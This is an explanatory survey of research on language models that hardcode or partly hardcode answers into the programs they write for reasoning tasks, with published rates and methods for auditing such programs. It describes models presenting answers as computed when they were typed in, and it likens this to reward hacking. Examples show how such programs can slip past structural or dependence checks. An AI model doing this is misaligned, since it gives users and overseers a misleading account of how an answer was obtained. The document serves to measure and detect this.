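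This is not smuggling, because someone could check each entry in the list against the picture without knowing the answer, and the function still has to select and count. It would be smuggling if the list had a field such as `in_both_places: True`. The PIPS evaluator checks whether the code uses its input to compute the answer, and a program that counted those fields would arguably pass. So we still need to check where values came from when they are in a list of inputs instead of the code. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the step from raw input to symbols "still lacks faithfulness guarantees".

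The program could instead analyze the pixels in Python, which would avoid relying on the model's own reading of the image. In another example, a program written this way crashed because the image file it tried to open did not exist.

The PIPS program returns the correct answer, but it decides what is "in front" and "behind" by comparing only x coordinates. It counts the yellow cube, whereas the earlier program's comments had only the blue sphere in both places. At least one of the two accounts is wrong, and PIPS may have reached 1 by luck. The program is still independent, because the class depends on where the answer came from and doesn't guarantee a good translation.

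A formal language can also be too weak to express the question. Some problems in BlocksWorld, a planning benchmark about rearranging stacks of blocks, add rules that PDDL can't express, such as a requirement for exactly five stacks. A model can approximate such a rule by letting the planner put a block on the table only if the goal has that block on the table. The approximation may be wrong, but the answer isn't smuggled. Amonkar and colleagues count the result as independent because the model read the restriction off the stated goal.

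Other rules can't be handled by reading alone. Suppose a problem requires all the multiples of 3 to be in one tower, in ascending order. To write this as a PDDL goal, the model has to work out the tower and list its blocks. Amonkar and colleagues label such a program partly fixed even if the language allows nothing else, and they point out that fixing a decision can be harmless or necessary. The planner still finds the moves, so it is accurate to tell a user that the planner found the plan, but not that it checked the rule about multiples of 3.

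### When it depends on what the reader was promised

Steering is the clearest case of this kind. A reader who wants any valid seating gets one from the steered program, and running it confirms that the trace answer obeys the rules as written. But suppose software offers a meeting time to people who each prefer a different slot, and tells them that a solver picked it. If the model had already settled on that slot and arranged the search to return it, the slot would be valid, but the solver would not have chosen it in any sense those people care about.

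Fact-checking raises a different difficulty, because the software that runs the program may itself be a language model. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Codex to turn a claim into a short program. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program first calls `Verify` on the part about Cameron. It then calls `Question` to find out who directed the film, and `Verify` again to check whether that person was born in Canada. The last line joins the two `Verify` results with "and".

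The program restates parts of the claim without assuming they are true. `Verify` checks whether a statement is true and can return true or false, so writing the program in this form is not smuggling. However, another language model, FLAN-T5, answers the calls to `Verify` and `Question`, and only the final "and" is ordinary logic. In some experiments FLAN-T5 had documents to consult, and in others it answered from memory.

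The program shows how the system broke the claim down, but executing it doesn't make the verdict reliable. Pan and colleagues had people examine 100 wrong verdicts on claims that needed two pieces of evidence. In 71 of them, the program was correct and FLAN-T5 had given a wrong answer.

At the extreme, a program could pass the whole claim to a single `Verify` call. It would contain no smuggled answer, but it would explain nothing. This shortcut is most tempting when a claim's wording doesn't reveal the steps needed to check it. To check that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, for example, a program should look up when he lived and when the laptop was invented. Pan and colleagues report that Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims like this.

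Some tasks have no algorithm. Stein and colleagues give emotion understanding and summarization as examples. If a user asks how the writer of a letter feels and insists on a program, `print("sad")` may be the most honest one available. The answer is hardcoded, which is not deceptive if the user knows that the model made the judgment, but presenting it as a computed result would be misleading.

Asking for a more elaborate program doesn't help. On tasks that mostly had no algorithm, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 19.9% with chain-of-thought, 16.6% when it wrote ordinary programs, and 15.1% when PIPS pushed it to write nontrivial ones. These are harmonic means, which low scores pull down sharply. A program that scored the letter's words for sadness would look more rigorous than `print("sad")`, but the model would have to invent the scores and could choose them to suit the answer it already had. PIPS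 therefore has the model estimate beforehand whether code is likely to help, and lets it answer in prose if not.

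## How often programs carry an answer they did not compute

Published rates of hardcoding range from under 3% of programs to more than half. Stein and colleagues reported the highest rate, for Program of Thoughts prompting on questions that suit code. Al-Khalili and colleagues found a rate of 16% for StarCoder2 on grade-school math, and Amonkar and colleagues found 2.6% for three newer reasoning models on scheduling, logic and planning problems.

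The researchers used different definitions, prompts, models and tasks, so these rates don't contradict each other, but no single rate can serve as the base rate for programs in general. Within each study, the rate varies a lot between tasks or models, and these differences are better evidence about when smuggling is likely.

### Program of Thoughts on hard reasoning tasks

Stein and colleagues used 30 benchmarks. Twenty-three were the tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and the other seven covered images, family relationships and competition math. To find the questions that suit code, they had a language model answer ten yes/no questions about each one, such as whether it has a known exact procedure. They counted a question as algorithmic if at least eight answers were yes. Most questions were algorithmic in 17 of the benchmarks.

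On these algorithmic tasks, more than 50% of the programs that Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote under Program of Thoughts prompting had a hardcoded return value. Another 11.5% returned the wrong type of value and 6.3% had syntax errors.

The definition of hardcoding comes from the evaluator in PIPS, the paper's own method. The evaluator combines a Python interpreter with a language model that looks for faults in each program. Of its eight criteria, the one that catches hardcoding is input dependence: "Does the code use the input symbols to compute the answer?" The evaluator's instructions allow a program to be specialized to one question. For example, a decision tree with branches written for that question passes, as long as it uses the input.

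This definition fits PIPS programs well, because PIPS puts the facts from the question in a separate list. It fits Program of Thoughts less well, because those programs take no input and the model has to type the question's numbers into the code. Stein and colleagues do not explain how they applied the definition to these programs, and they do not report checking the evaluator's labels against human ones. If the evaluator sometimes mistook numbers from the question for a typed-in answer, the true rate is lower than 50%. The hardcoded example they print is a clear case, because the model counts objects in comments and then types in the counts, but it is only one program.

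They also give the percentage of nontrivial programs for each task and model. Averaged over the 17 algorithmic benchmarks, it is 46% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 59% for GPT-4.1-mini and 54% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Some of the remaining programs may have had faults other than hardcoding, so subtracting these averages from 100% does not reliably give the hardcoding rates. The averages still suggest that the problem was not limited to Gemini.

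The share of nontrivial programs varied greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. For Gemini, 98.1% of programs were nontrivial on Object Counting, but none were on CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships. Accuracy was not necessarily higher on tasks with more nontrivial programs. Gemini got 11.9% of the Object Counting questions right and 58.8% of the CLUTRR ones. On CLUTRR, o4-mini got 80.0% right, although only 1.2% of its programs were nontrivial. Accuracy alone would therefore make program-aided reasoning look effective on CLUTRR, even though the programs did almost nothing.

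### Math word problems

Al-Khalili and colleagues studied five models: GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and StarCoder2 15B. They took grade-school word problems from ASDiv, leaving out the simplest and keeping those that need, for example, a least common multiple or a system of equations. They then gave three of the models MATH500, a harder set that includes high-school competition problems.

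Their class closest to hardcoded programs is "No Logic", for programs that return a result without doing the processing. To label thousands of programs, they trained a small decision tree on 210 human-labeled programs. The tree uses only counts of code features, such as function calls, arithmetic operations, loops and unused variables, not the program's meaning. It was right on 81% of held-out labeled programs, compared with 73% for o3-mini.

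StarCoder2 had the most notable rate of "No Logic" programs on ASDiv, at 16%. This is probably an undercount. On the held-back programs, the tree found only 68% of those that people had labeled "No Logic", although 91% of the "No Logic" labels it assigned were correct. If the same error rates hold for StarCoder2, the real share is about 16% × 0.91 / 0.68, or 21%. This estimate is rough because there were only 90 held-back programs, drawn from all five models.

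Al-Khalili and colleagues also report a broader category, "ungrounded" programs, which adds brute-force searches and disorganized code to "No Logic". The ungrounded share was 43% for Llama 3.1, 29% for StarCoder2, 26% for GPT-4, 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Qwen2.5. These shares are not rates of smuggling, because a brute-force search does compute its answer. Brute force made up 20 of GPT-4's 26 percentage points, so at most 6% of its programs can have been "No Logic".

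But programs in the grounded classes can contain smuggled steps. The researchers examined 20 programs by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 that the tree had classed as using basic arithmetic, to find out why this class did badly. In eight of them, the model had worked out one step itself and hardcoded a wrong result, which then affected the rest of the code. None of the six classes separates out these partly hardcoded programs.

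"No Logic" programs were often about as accurate as programs that solved the problem with library calls, and sometimes much more accurate:

| Model | ASDiv, No Logic | ASDiv, library calls | MATH500, No Logic | MATH500, library calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.7% | 90.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.6% | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| StarCoder2 | 61.5% | 48% | 46.1% | 10% |
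| Llama 3.1 | 57.5% | 35.7% | not tested | not tested |

Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 memorize answers. That may be right, especially for StarCoder2 on MATH500, where it got 46.1% of competition problems right by typing in the answer and, strangely, only 10% by calling a library. The MATH problems date from 2021, so they could have been in the model's training data.

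But the rows cover different sets of problems. A model may hardcode mostly when the numbers are small enough to handle without help, and its hardcoded programs would then score well because those problems are easier. The stronger models also wrote so few ungrounded programs on ASDiv that the researchers don't conclude much from their scores.

### Reasoning models on constraint problems

Amonkar and colleagues are the only ones of these researchers who compared each program with the reasoning before it. They collected 2,000 outputs from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 100 problems from each of four benchmarks:

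- Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that suits everyone.
- Meeting Planning asks for a day's route around a city that meets as many friends as possible.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles.
- BlocksWorld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

GPT-OSS and Qwen attempted every problem twice, once in Python and once in a declarative language (PDDL for BlocksWorld, Z3 for the other benchmarks). DeepSeek used one language per benchmark. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose". A separate model, Gemma 4, then labeled each paragraph of the trace and compared the trace with the program.

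The models mostly did not follow the instruction. In 85% of traces they did at least some of the solving, by assigning, testing or ruling out values, and this took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of traces, the paragraphs with this solving contained a complete answer, so before starting to write the program, the model usually had an answer it could smuggle in.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the trace: 47 were hardcoded (2.6%), 88 were partly fixed (4.9%) and 28 were steered (1.6%). Nearly all the others searched for the answer again from scratch. This is wasteful, but it shows that a model can solve a problem in its trace and still write a program that computes the answer.

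The labels look fairly reliable, though few people checked them. One annotator agreed with 38 of 40 program labels after seeing the judge's evidence. The most important check for this rate is whether the judge missed any smuggling, but the annotator reviewed only 10 programs labeled independent, agreeing with all 10 labels. The judge labeled about 1,600 programs independent, so if it had missed smuggling in 3% of them, the number of smuggling cases would rise from 163 to about 210, or 12% of the programs that ran.

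The 2.6% hardcoding rate is an average over groups with very different rates. GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, all in Python, with 40 on Meeting Planning and 7 on BlocksWorld. Of its 100 Python programs for Meeting Planning, 93 ran. Of those 93, 40 (43%) were hardcoded and 11 more were partly fixed, so 55% had some smuggling, compared with 9% across the whole study.

### Differences in definition

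Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from what the researchers counted. The table takes four programs like those in the previous section and gives the label each would probably receive:

| Program | Stein and colleagues | Al-Khalili and colleagues | Amonkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a finished seating plan | Hardcoded | No Logic | Hardcoded |
| Counts objects in comments, then types in the counts | Hardcoded | No Logic | Hardcoded |
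| Fixes Bob's chair, then searches for the others | Passes | Brute force | Partly fixed |
| Multiplies 4 by 13 to get their least common multiple | Passes | No Logic | Partly fixed |

The definitions differ most on programs that do part of the computation. Amonkar and colleagues have a class for these, while the input dependence criterion passes many of them. This difference makes the gap between the highest and lowest rates harder to explain. Stein and colleagues' test is lenient as defined and should give a lower rate than the others, but they reported the highest one. Either their evaluator flagged many programs it should have passed, or the models hardcoded far more often in their setting.

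The choice of denominator matters much less. Amonkar and colleagues left out programs that crashed or printed nothing, many of them Z3 programs by Qwen that called nonexistent functions. Including all 2,000 outputs in the denominator would lower the hardcoding rate from 2.6% to 2.4%.

### The prompt and the language

Some prompts did more than others to discourage smuggling. Program of Thoughts prompts for a program that answers the question. On ASDiv, Al-Khalili and colleagues used PAL's worked examples, which show calculations without giving their results. Amonkar and colleagues explicitly told the models to let the program do the solving. The rate of hardcoding falls from the first of these prompts to the last, but the models and tasks also differ between studies, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that stricter prompts reduce hardcoding.

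Better evidence comes from comparisons within the studies, where researchers changed the prompt and kept the problems the same. When Amonkar and colleagues added a stronger warning to the prompt, the number of hardcoded Meeting Planning programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to 0 with one wording and to 1 with another. So the prompt has a large effect on hardcoding, at least for this model and task.

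The choice of language appears to have a similar effect. GPT-OSS did the same 100 Meeting Planning problems in Python and in Z3:

| | Python | Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a complete answer | 85 | 63 |
| Hardcoded programs | 40 | 0 |
| Partly fixed programs | 11 | 14 |
| Independent programs | 42 | 60 |
| No output | 7 | 25 |

The model reached a complete answer less often in Z3, but that can't fully explain the lack of hardcoding there, because the model still had 63 complete answers available and hardcoded none of them.

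Amonkar and colleagues suggest that whether a model hardcodes an answer depends on how much of the search the language leaves to the model. In Meeting Planning, the route depends on the order in which you visit your friends. In Z3, the model states the constraints and the solver finds the order. In Python, the model has to write a search over possible orders that tracks travel and waiting times, and for a small problem it is easier for the model to find a route itself and print it. Calendar Scheduling fits this explanation, because trying every start time takes one short loop in Python and GPT-OSS hardcoded nothing there. Their measurements support the explanation for solving in the trace, which took up a much larger share of the trace in Python than in Z3 on Meeting Planning, but only a slightly larger share on Calendar Scheduling and ZebraLogic.

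For hardcoding, though, the comparison is flawed because the Z3 prompts, unlike the Python prompt, listed the steps the program should take, including encoding every constraint, calling the solver and retrieving its solution. A hardcoded program skips those steps, so the list may have discouraged hardcoding regardless of the language. Testing Python with an equally detailed list would show how much of the difference is due to the language.

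Z3 didn't reduce partial smuggling either. It appeared in 14 Z3 programs and 11 Python programs. A quarter of the Z3 programs also produced no output, so switching to Z3 to avoid hardcoding may cause more failures instead.

### The model

On the same Meeting Planning problems in Python, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote no hardcoded programs, even though DeepSeek reached a complete answer it could have copied in 97 traces and Qwen did in all 100. Most of their programs were independent. A few (13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen) were steered, and these tended to try friends in the order already chosen in the trace.

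The three models were given the same instructions, so the difference must come from the models or the settings they ran with, but it is not clear which difference matters. GPT-OSS wrote much shorter traces, averaging 1,892 tokens against 15,310 for Qwen and 26,572 for DeepSeek, and perhaps a model that puts less effort into reasoning also puts less into the program. Training could matter too. Amonkar and colleagues compare hardcoding to reward hacking, in which a coding model writes the expected test results into its code to pass the tests, but they don't test whether training that rewards passing tests made GPT-OSS more likely to hardcode.

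Newer models do not reliably smuggle answers less often. On ASDiv, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 wrote fewer ungrounded programs than the three older models. Al-Khalili and colleagues present this as a difference between generations, but they prompted these two without worked examples, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-OSS is newer than all five and hardcoded more often on Meeting Planning than StarCoder2 did on ASDiv.

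On the algorithmic benchmarks, o4-mini, a reasoning model, wrote a smaller share of nontrivial programs than GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model. Being able to reason outside the program might reduce hardcoding, but it also gives a model more chance to reach an answer that it can copy. An ordinary model asked only for code has to reason inside the program or not at all. That would explain why GPT-4o-mini often solved MATH500 problems in comments, and it may explain why Gemini's Program of Thoughts outputs were nearly as long as its chain-of-thought outputs, averaging 1,334 tokens against 1,476.

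### Harder problems and problems that don't suit code

The share of "No Logic" and brute-force programs was twice as high on MATH500 as on ASDiv, while the share of programs that used library calls was half as high. StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often just returned an answer. Al-Khalili and colleagues suggest that complicated problems lead models to use text instead of code. They cite experiments by Yongchao Chen and colleagues in which some GPT models favored text over code depending on the complexity of the task. Amonkar and colleagues cite the same experiments, along with CodeSteer, a system for guiding models between code and text, to support the claim that models often reason in text when code would work better.

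The four sets of OmniMath competition problems that Stein and colleagues used have a similar pattern. Sets 3 and 4 are harder than sets 1 and 2, judging by how often the models solved them with chain-of-thought. The table gives the percentage of questions that count as algorithmic and the percentage of each model's Program of Thoughts outputs that were nontrivial:

| OmniMath set | Algorithmic questions | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
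|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 57.5% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 46.9% | 63.1% | 56.9% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 15.6% | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 30.5% | 16.2% | 28.7% | 31.2% |

All three models wrote far fewer nontrivial programs for the harder sets, but those sets also contain far fewer questions that suit code. A hard competition problem may require a proof or a clever observation, after which there is little left to compute. So it is unclear whether models hardcode because a problem is difficult or because a program wouldn't help much. The comparison between ASDiv and MATH500 has the same weakness, and the worked examples in the prompts also differed between the two sets.

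A better predictor may be how hard a question is to program compared with how hard it is to answer directly. This is conjecture, but it fits the tasks with the highest rates. A model can often read a short story about a family and say who is whose grandson, but a program needs rules for every relationship that might come up. A small Meeting Planning problem is also easier to answer directly than to program in Python. By contrast, simple code can count a long list of objects, while a person or a model easily loses count. The conjecture would also explain why Codex had so few answers to smuggle on grade-school math, which it could program more easily than answer directly.

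Word Sorting, a BIG-Bench Extra Hard task, would be a good place to test this because it mixes two types of question. Some ask for a list of words in the order of an altered alphabet, which takes a few lines of Python. Others give a step-by-step attempt at sorting and ask which step contains the first mistake. Stein and colleagues had three models choose between code and prose for one question of each type, and all three chose code for the sorting question and prose for the one about the mistake. Under Program of Thoughts, which requires code for both, 48.8% of Gemini's programs were nontrivial. If the trivial ones were mostly for the questions about mistakes, that would support the conjecture, but the published rate combines both types of question.

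### Current models and other tasks

The two higher estimates come from StarCoder2, GPT-4 and Gemini-2.0-Flash, which are several generations behind current systems, so the rates for current systems may be much higher or lower. The 2026 measurements by Amonkar and colleagues cover newer models, but only ones whose full reasoning traces are public. The companies behind closed models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, release summaries of the reasoning at best, so outside researchers can't measure how often those models solve the problem before they write the program.

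Outsiders who can't see a closed model's reasoning trace could still measure hardcoding, because they can read its programs. Stein and colleagues classified programs written by o4-mini without seeing its trace. Outsiders would mainly miss steering, along with some partly fixed programs in which something the model deduced looks like part of the question.

The rate of hardcoding affects how much a reader should learn from a run. In the earlier example, an independent program that often repeats the trace's errors raised confidence in the answer from 80% to 89%. If 2.6% of programs are hardcoded and the reader can't tell which, the figure is still 89% after rounding. At GPT-OSS's 43% rate on Meeting Planning, confidence rises only to 85%, so hardcoding removes about half of the gain.

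Anyone who relies on such programs should therefore estimate the rate for their own model, prompt and type of problem. If a random sample of 100 programs contains no hardcoded ones, the true rate is very likely below 3%, but only for problems like those in the sample. GPT-OSS hardcoded none of its 100 Calendar Scheduling programs in Python, but its rate on Meeting Planning was much higher.

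## Testing the program by reading it and by changing its inputs

To estimate how often a model smuggles answers, an auditor has to judge individual programs. Without seeing the model's reasoning trace, the auditor can either read the code to find out what the answer depends on, or change the question's data and rerun the program to see whether the answer changes as it should. An auditor can spot a bare constant in seconds by reading, but a program can look correct and still give the wrong answer when a number changes.

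### Following the answer back through the code

Dependence tracing is the backward reading described earlier, from the printed value to the literals it came from. For StarCoder2's cards program, this takes three steps:

1. The last line returns `result`.
2. The line before it sets `result` to `lcm`.
3. The line before that sets `lcm` to the literal 340, where the path ends.

The program's output doesn't depend on 20 or 17, so an auditor could delete the lines containing them and the program would still return 340. Auditors should flag any program whose output depends on none of the question's data.

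In the program that calls `math.lcm`, the returned value depends on `cards_per_pack` and `envelopes_per_pack`, so tracing it back leads to two numbers, 20 and 17. Both are in the question, and deleting the line that sets either variable would make the program crash.

Branches and loops need more care, because a value can determine what the program prints without appearing in the output. In the independent seating program, the printed chairs come from `permutations([1, 2, 3])`. An auditor who followed only the assignments would miss both seating rules, which are in the `if` statement. The path has to include every condition that determines whether the printing line runs. In a solver program, the path also has to pass through the solver. It doesn't if the program gives Z3 all the right constraints but then prints a value that Z3 didn't return.

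A flag does not prove that a program smuggles in its answer. The program about whether an apple sinks would be flagged because the question contains no numbers, but the program's literals are premises, not the answer.

A program can also avoid the flag without computing its answer. This invented example does so:

```python
import math

def solution():
    cards_per_pack = 20
    envelopes_per_pack = 17
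    common_factor = math.gcd(cards_per_pack, envelopes_per_pack)
    return 340 * common_factor
```

The greatest common divisor of 20 and 17 is 1, so the program returns 340. Its output depends on both numbers, so a tool that checked only for dependence would pass the program, but a person reading it would probably wonder where the 340 came from.

### The Code-Structure Judge

Reading thousands of programs this way takes too long. The decision tree that Al-Khalili and colleagues used instead, which they call the Code-Structure Judge, doesn't follow values through the code. Software parses each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and counts six features. The table gives those counts for the two original cards programs and the invented one:

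| Feature | `lcm = 340` | `math.lcm` | `340 * common_factor` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Import statements | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Built-in operations, such as `+` or `<` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Control flow, such as `if` or `for` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variables defined but not used | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variables used but not defined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decision tree has a maximum depth of 5, so it reaches a label after at most five comparisons, each checking whether one count is above a threshold. More elaborate classifiers did no better.

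The tree beat o3-mini overall by 81% to 73%, a difference of only about seven of the 90 held-back programs. The gap was wider for the "No Logic" category, where the tree identified 68% of the programs that people had labeled that way and o3-mini identified 37%.

o3-mini did worse than six counts, even though Al-Khalili and colleagues set it to high reasoning effort. It tended to mistake copied lines for logic, so it labeled such programs "Primitive", the class for solutions in simple arithmetic. Only 56% of the programs it labeled "Primitive" belonged there. The prompt included a warning that a program that only transcribes information also counts as "No Logic", but it included no example programs. A better prompt might ask the model to list the lines that the returned value depends on before it chooses a label. People agreed more when they marked lines first, but nobody has tested whether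 this helps o3-mini.

The tree also cannot distinguish programs with the same feature counts, if it uses only those counts. In two of the published mistakes, it labeled both programs "Disorganized", but people labeled the one that adds 91 and 100 "Primitive" and the one that contains `lcm = 4 * 13` "No Logic". By the published list of features, each program has one function call and one operation.

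Mistakes of this kind were common in some classes. The tree put 16 of GPT-4o-mini's programs in "Disorganized", but Al-Khalili and colleagues found that 14 of them belonged elsewhere, including five in "No Logic". Once someone has measured its error rates, the tree is useful for estimating how common a type of program is across a large collection, but it can't show that an individual program is free of answer smuggling.

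### Why extra computation hides a typed-in answer

An auditor who counts function calls or loops learns how much code a program contains, but not whether the answer needs that code. Suppose StarCoder2's program also contained the line `check = math.lcm(cards_per_pack, envelopes_per_pack)` and still returned the typed-in 340. It would then have an import and a library call and use both numbers, and a quick reader would see the right function with the right arguments. Dependence tracing catches this because `check` is not on the path to the answer. It doesn't catch `340 * common_factor` as easily, because that extra computation is on the path but happens to have no effect on this question.

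Unused content can be a warning sign. In *FLARE*, Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) had language models write a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and then write out a simulated search through it. They looked for facts and relations that were in the program but not in the search, and found 3.6% fewer unused relations where the reasoning succeeded. The difference is small, and the model rather than Prolog produced the search, so an unused relation may only mean that the simulation skipped a step. Questions also often include irrelevant details, so an unused number is a reason to look more closely at the program but not to reject it.

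A check of how a program looks becomes less informative once the model gets feedback from it. Stein and colleagues built their evaluator into a loop that sends flagged programs back to the model for revision. They report up to 75.6% fewer hardcoded programs than with Program of Thoughts, but they used the same criteria for the feedback and the count. Some of the revised programs may only look as if they compute the answer. Identifying those would take a test outside the loop, such as running the programs on different data.

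### Changing a number in the question

If the envelopes come in packs of 15 instead of 17, the smallest number of cards is 60, which is 3 packs of cards and 4 packs of envelopes. An auditor can change `envelopes_per_pack` to 15 in each program and run it again. The program that calls `math.lcm` prints 60, but the hardcoded program still prints 340.

A third program might multiply the two pack sizes, which gives 340 for the original question and 300 for the changed one. The change in output shows that the program uses the question's data and doesn't just print a typed-in 340. But like `lcm = 4 * 13`, it relies on the two numbers having no common factor. The model may have believed that multiplying always gives the least common multiple, or it may have checked for common factors itself and left that check out of the code. We can't tell which from the output.

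The choice of new number matters:

| New envelope pack | Right answer | Hardcoded | Multiplies | `340 * common_factor` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 340 | 300 | 1,700 |
| 19 | 380 | 340 | 380 | 340 |
| 34 | 340 | 340 | 680 | 680 |

With 19, the program that multiplies still gets the right answer, because 20 and 19, like the original pair, have no common factor. With 34, the hardcoded program passes because the right answer is still 340. Only 15 exposes all three faulty programs. A good change alters the right answer and removes any property of the original numbers that let a faulty method work.

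The auditor has to run the same program on the new data, not give the model the new question. A model that hardcoded 340 could write a new program with `lcm = 60`, which would be correct but also hardcoded. Asking again tests whether the model can solve this type of problem, not whether the original program computed its answer.

How easy the test is depends on how the model wrote the program. The programs that PIPS produces take the question's facts as a separate input, so the auditor can supply different ones. In most other programs, the auditor has to find each number in the source and edit it everywhere it occurs. Some programs have no inputs to edit. For example, a program that consists only of `print(340)` has no 17 in it, so the auditor can tell that the answer is hardcoded without running the program again.

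When a question contains several numbers, changing only one is not enough to test the program. In the partly fixed itinerary that Amonkar and colleagues print, the program GPT-OSS-120B wrote has the visit to Barbara fixed in advance. If the journey took 20 minutes instead of 7, the program would correctly move the meeting from 9:07 to 9:20. But if Barbara were not free until noon, it would still print a meeting at 9:07, because her hours are not in the code. The auditor should change each piece of data in turn and investigate any that the code leaves out.

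A program can fail on changed inputs without containing a smuggled answer. An otherwise sound program might search for a common multiple from 1 to 400, which is far enough for packs of 20 and 17. If the envelopes come in packs of 33 instead, the answer is 660 and the program finds nothing. The limit was careless, but the model could have chosen it without knowing the answer.

A program can pass every input change and still contain a smuggled answer. For example, it could return 340 if the envelope pack is 17 and call `math.lcm` otherwise. It would be right for every new number, but its answer to the original question would still be a constant. This is unlikely in practice, and anyone who reads the program will see it.

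### Questions with only two answers

A hardcoded answer is harder to expose when the question is yes-or-no. A program for the apple question might contain only `apple_sinks = False`. If the auditor replaces the apple with a cork, the right answer is still no, so the program passes.

The changes therefore need to be balanced, so that yes and no are equally likely to be right. A constant then passes each change half the time. If the changes are independent, it passes five of them with probability

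```
(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%
```

In a batch of 1,000 constant programs, about 31 would get through. Two more changes would reduce that to about 8.

Changing the inputs is a weaker test when most of the changes have the same right answer or when the changes are too similar. If the right answer is no for 80% of the changes, a program that always answers no has a 33% chance of passing five of five. Replacing an apple with a pear, a plum and a peach tests little more than a single replacement would, because a program that gets one right will probably get the others right too.

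An auditor who knows the right answers in advance can catch every program that always prints the same answer by testing one object that sinks and one that floats, because such a program can't get both right. A larger number of random changes is still useful for catching programs that compute something irrelevant and are right about half the time.

### Finding the right answers for the changed questions

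An auditor can see that a program still prints 340 after its inputs change without knowing that the correct answer is now 60. But the auditor needs the new answer to tell a correct program from one that wrongly multiplies, and benchmarks supply answers only for their original questions.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ReasonAgain*, get the new answers from a program. Their procedure has five steps:

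1. GPT-4o lists the values in a math question and gives each one a name.
2. The names replace the values in the question, and GPT-4o writes a Python function that takes the values as inputs.
3. The researchers run the function on the original values and discard it if it crashes or doesn't return the known answer.
4. GPT-4o proposes five new sets of values and rewrites the question for each.
5. The function computes the right answer for each new question.

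The second step is a good safeguard against smuggling because GPT-4o writes the function from a question with no numbers, so it has no answer to work out. The third step is weaker because it can keep a wrong function. A function that multiplies the two pack sizes would return 340 for the cards problem, which matches the known answer, so it would be kept. For packs of 15, it would then wrongly give 300 as the correct answer, and an auditor who trusted it would fail the good program and pass the bad one.

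Three experts checked 100 cases from GSM8K and 100 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They found errors in 8 of the GSM8K cases and 17 of the MATH cases. Most came from functions that didn't capture the right reasoning or from negative values for quantities that must be positive.

A small error rate in the new answers adds up over several changes. If 8% of them are wrong, independently of each other, a correct program fails at least one of five changes with probability 1 − 0.92^5, or 34%. With a 17% error rate, the probability is 61%. If one bad function tends to make all five answers for a question wrong, the probabilities are closer to 8% and 17%. An auditor should therefore examine a failed change before concluding that the program is wrong.

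The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Yu and colleagues tested whether four models really understood the original questions by giving them the changed ones. Using chain-of-thought, GPT-4o answered all five changed versions correctly for only 58.8% of the GSM8K questions it had originally got right, and for 34.3% of the MATH ones. The researchers conclude that models truly understand at most half of the questions, and say that errors in the reference answers don't affect the overall result. But if those errors are independent, a perfect solver would score only about 66% and 39%, not far above GPT-4o. Their figures for single changed questions are more convincing, because GPT-4o got 79.5% and 55.6% right, well below the 92% and 83% a perfect solver would get.

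The method also covers only some questions. After the third step, 1,121 of 2,000 GSM8K questions and 268 of 1,000 MATH questions remained. It does poorly on some topics, such as geometry, and the researchers tried it only on math. It discards questions that were hard for GPT-4o to turn into a working function, and those may be the questions on which a model is most likely to hardcode an answer. An auditor who tested only the remaining questions could therefore underestimate the rate of hardcoding.

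For a small problem, checking every possibility is a safer way to get the new answer. A loop that tries each number from 1 upward and stops at the first one divisible by both 20 and 15 is slow but hard to get wrong. Planning problems often have several right answers, so it is better to check the program's output with a validator than to compare it with a fixed answer. The validator for Meeting Planning checks an itinerary against travel times and everyone's available hours, but it also compares the number of friends met with the number in a reference solution. After a change to the inputs, that number may no longer be the maximum, so the problem may have to be solved again.

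An auditor can sometimes predict how changing the inputs should change the answer, without solving the new problem from scratch. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Doubling both pack sizes must double the smallest common multiple, so for packs of 40 and 34 a program should print 680. The hardcoded program prints 340, and the one that multiplies prints 1,360. Swapping the two pack sizes should not change the answer. This check is useful for some programs, but any program that prints a constant passes it.

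### Blocking a solution and solving again

If a program searches for a solution, an auditor can also test it by changing what the search is allowed to find. The seating problem, whose two valid answers are 1 2 3 and 1 3 2, is small enough to illustrate these tests.

Blocking means adding a constraint that rules out the solution the program just returned and then solving again. If a Z3 program returned 1 3 2, the auditor would add this to its solver, `s`:

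```python
s.add(Not(And(ann == 1, bob == 3, cy == 2)))
print(s.check())
```

`check` reports whether any solution is left. Deleting `break` from the earlier Python programs gives the same information, because the loop then prints every seating it accepts.

The independent program prints both seatings. The partly fixed program with `bob = 3` prints only 1 3 2, so once that seating is blocked, it would wrongly report that no other exists. This error shows that the program contains a restriction that the question doesn't. If the auditor already knows another valid seating, it is even quicker to require that seating and see whether the program accepts it.

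But a program that fixes `ann = 1` passes this test. Ann has chair 1 in both valid seatings, so the program still finds both. The steered program also passes, because it prints the same two seatings as the independent program, just in the opposite order.

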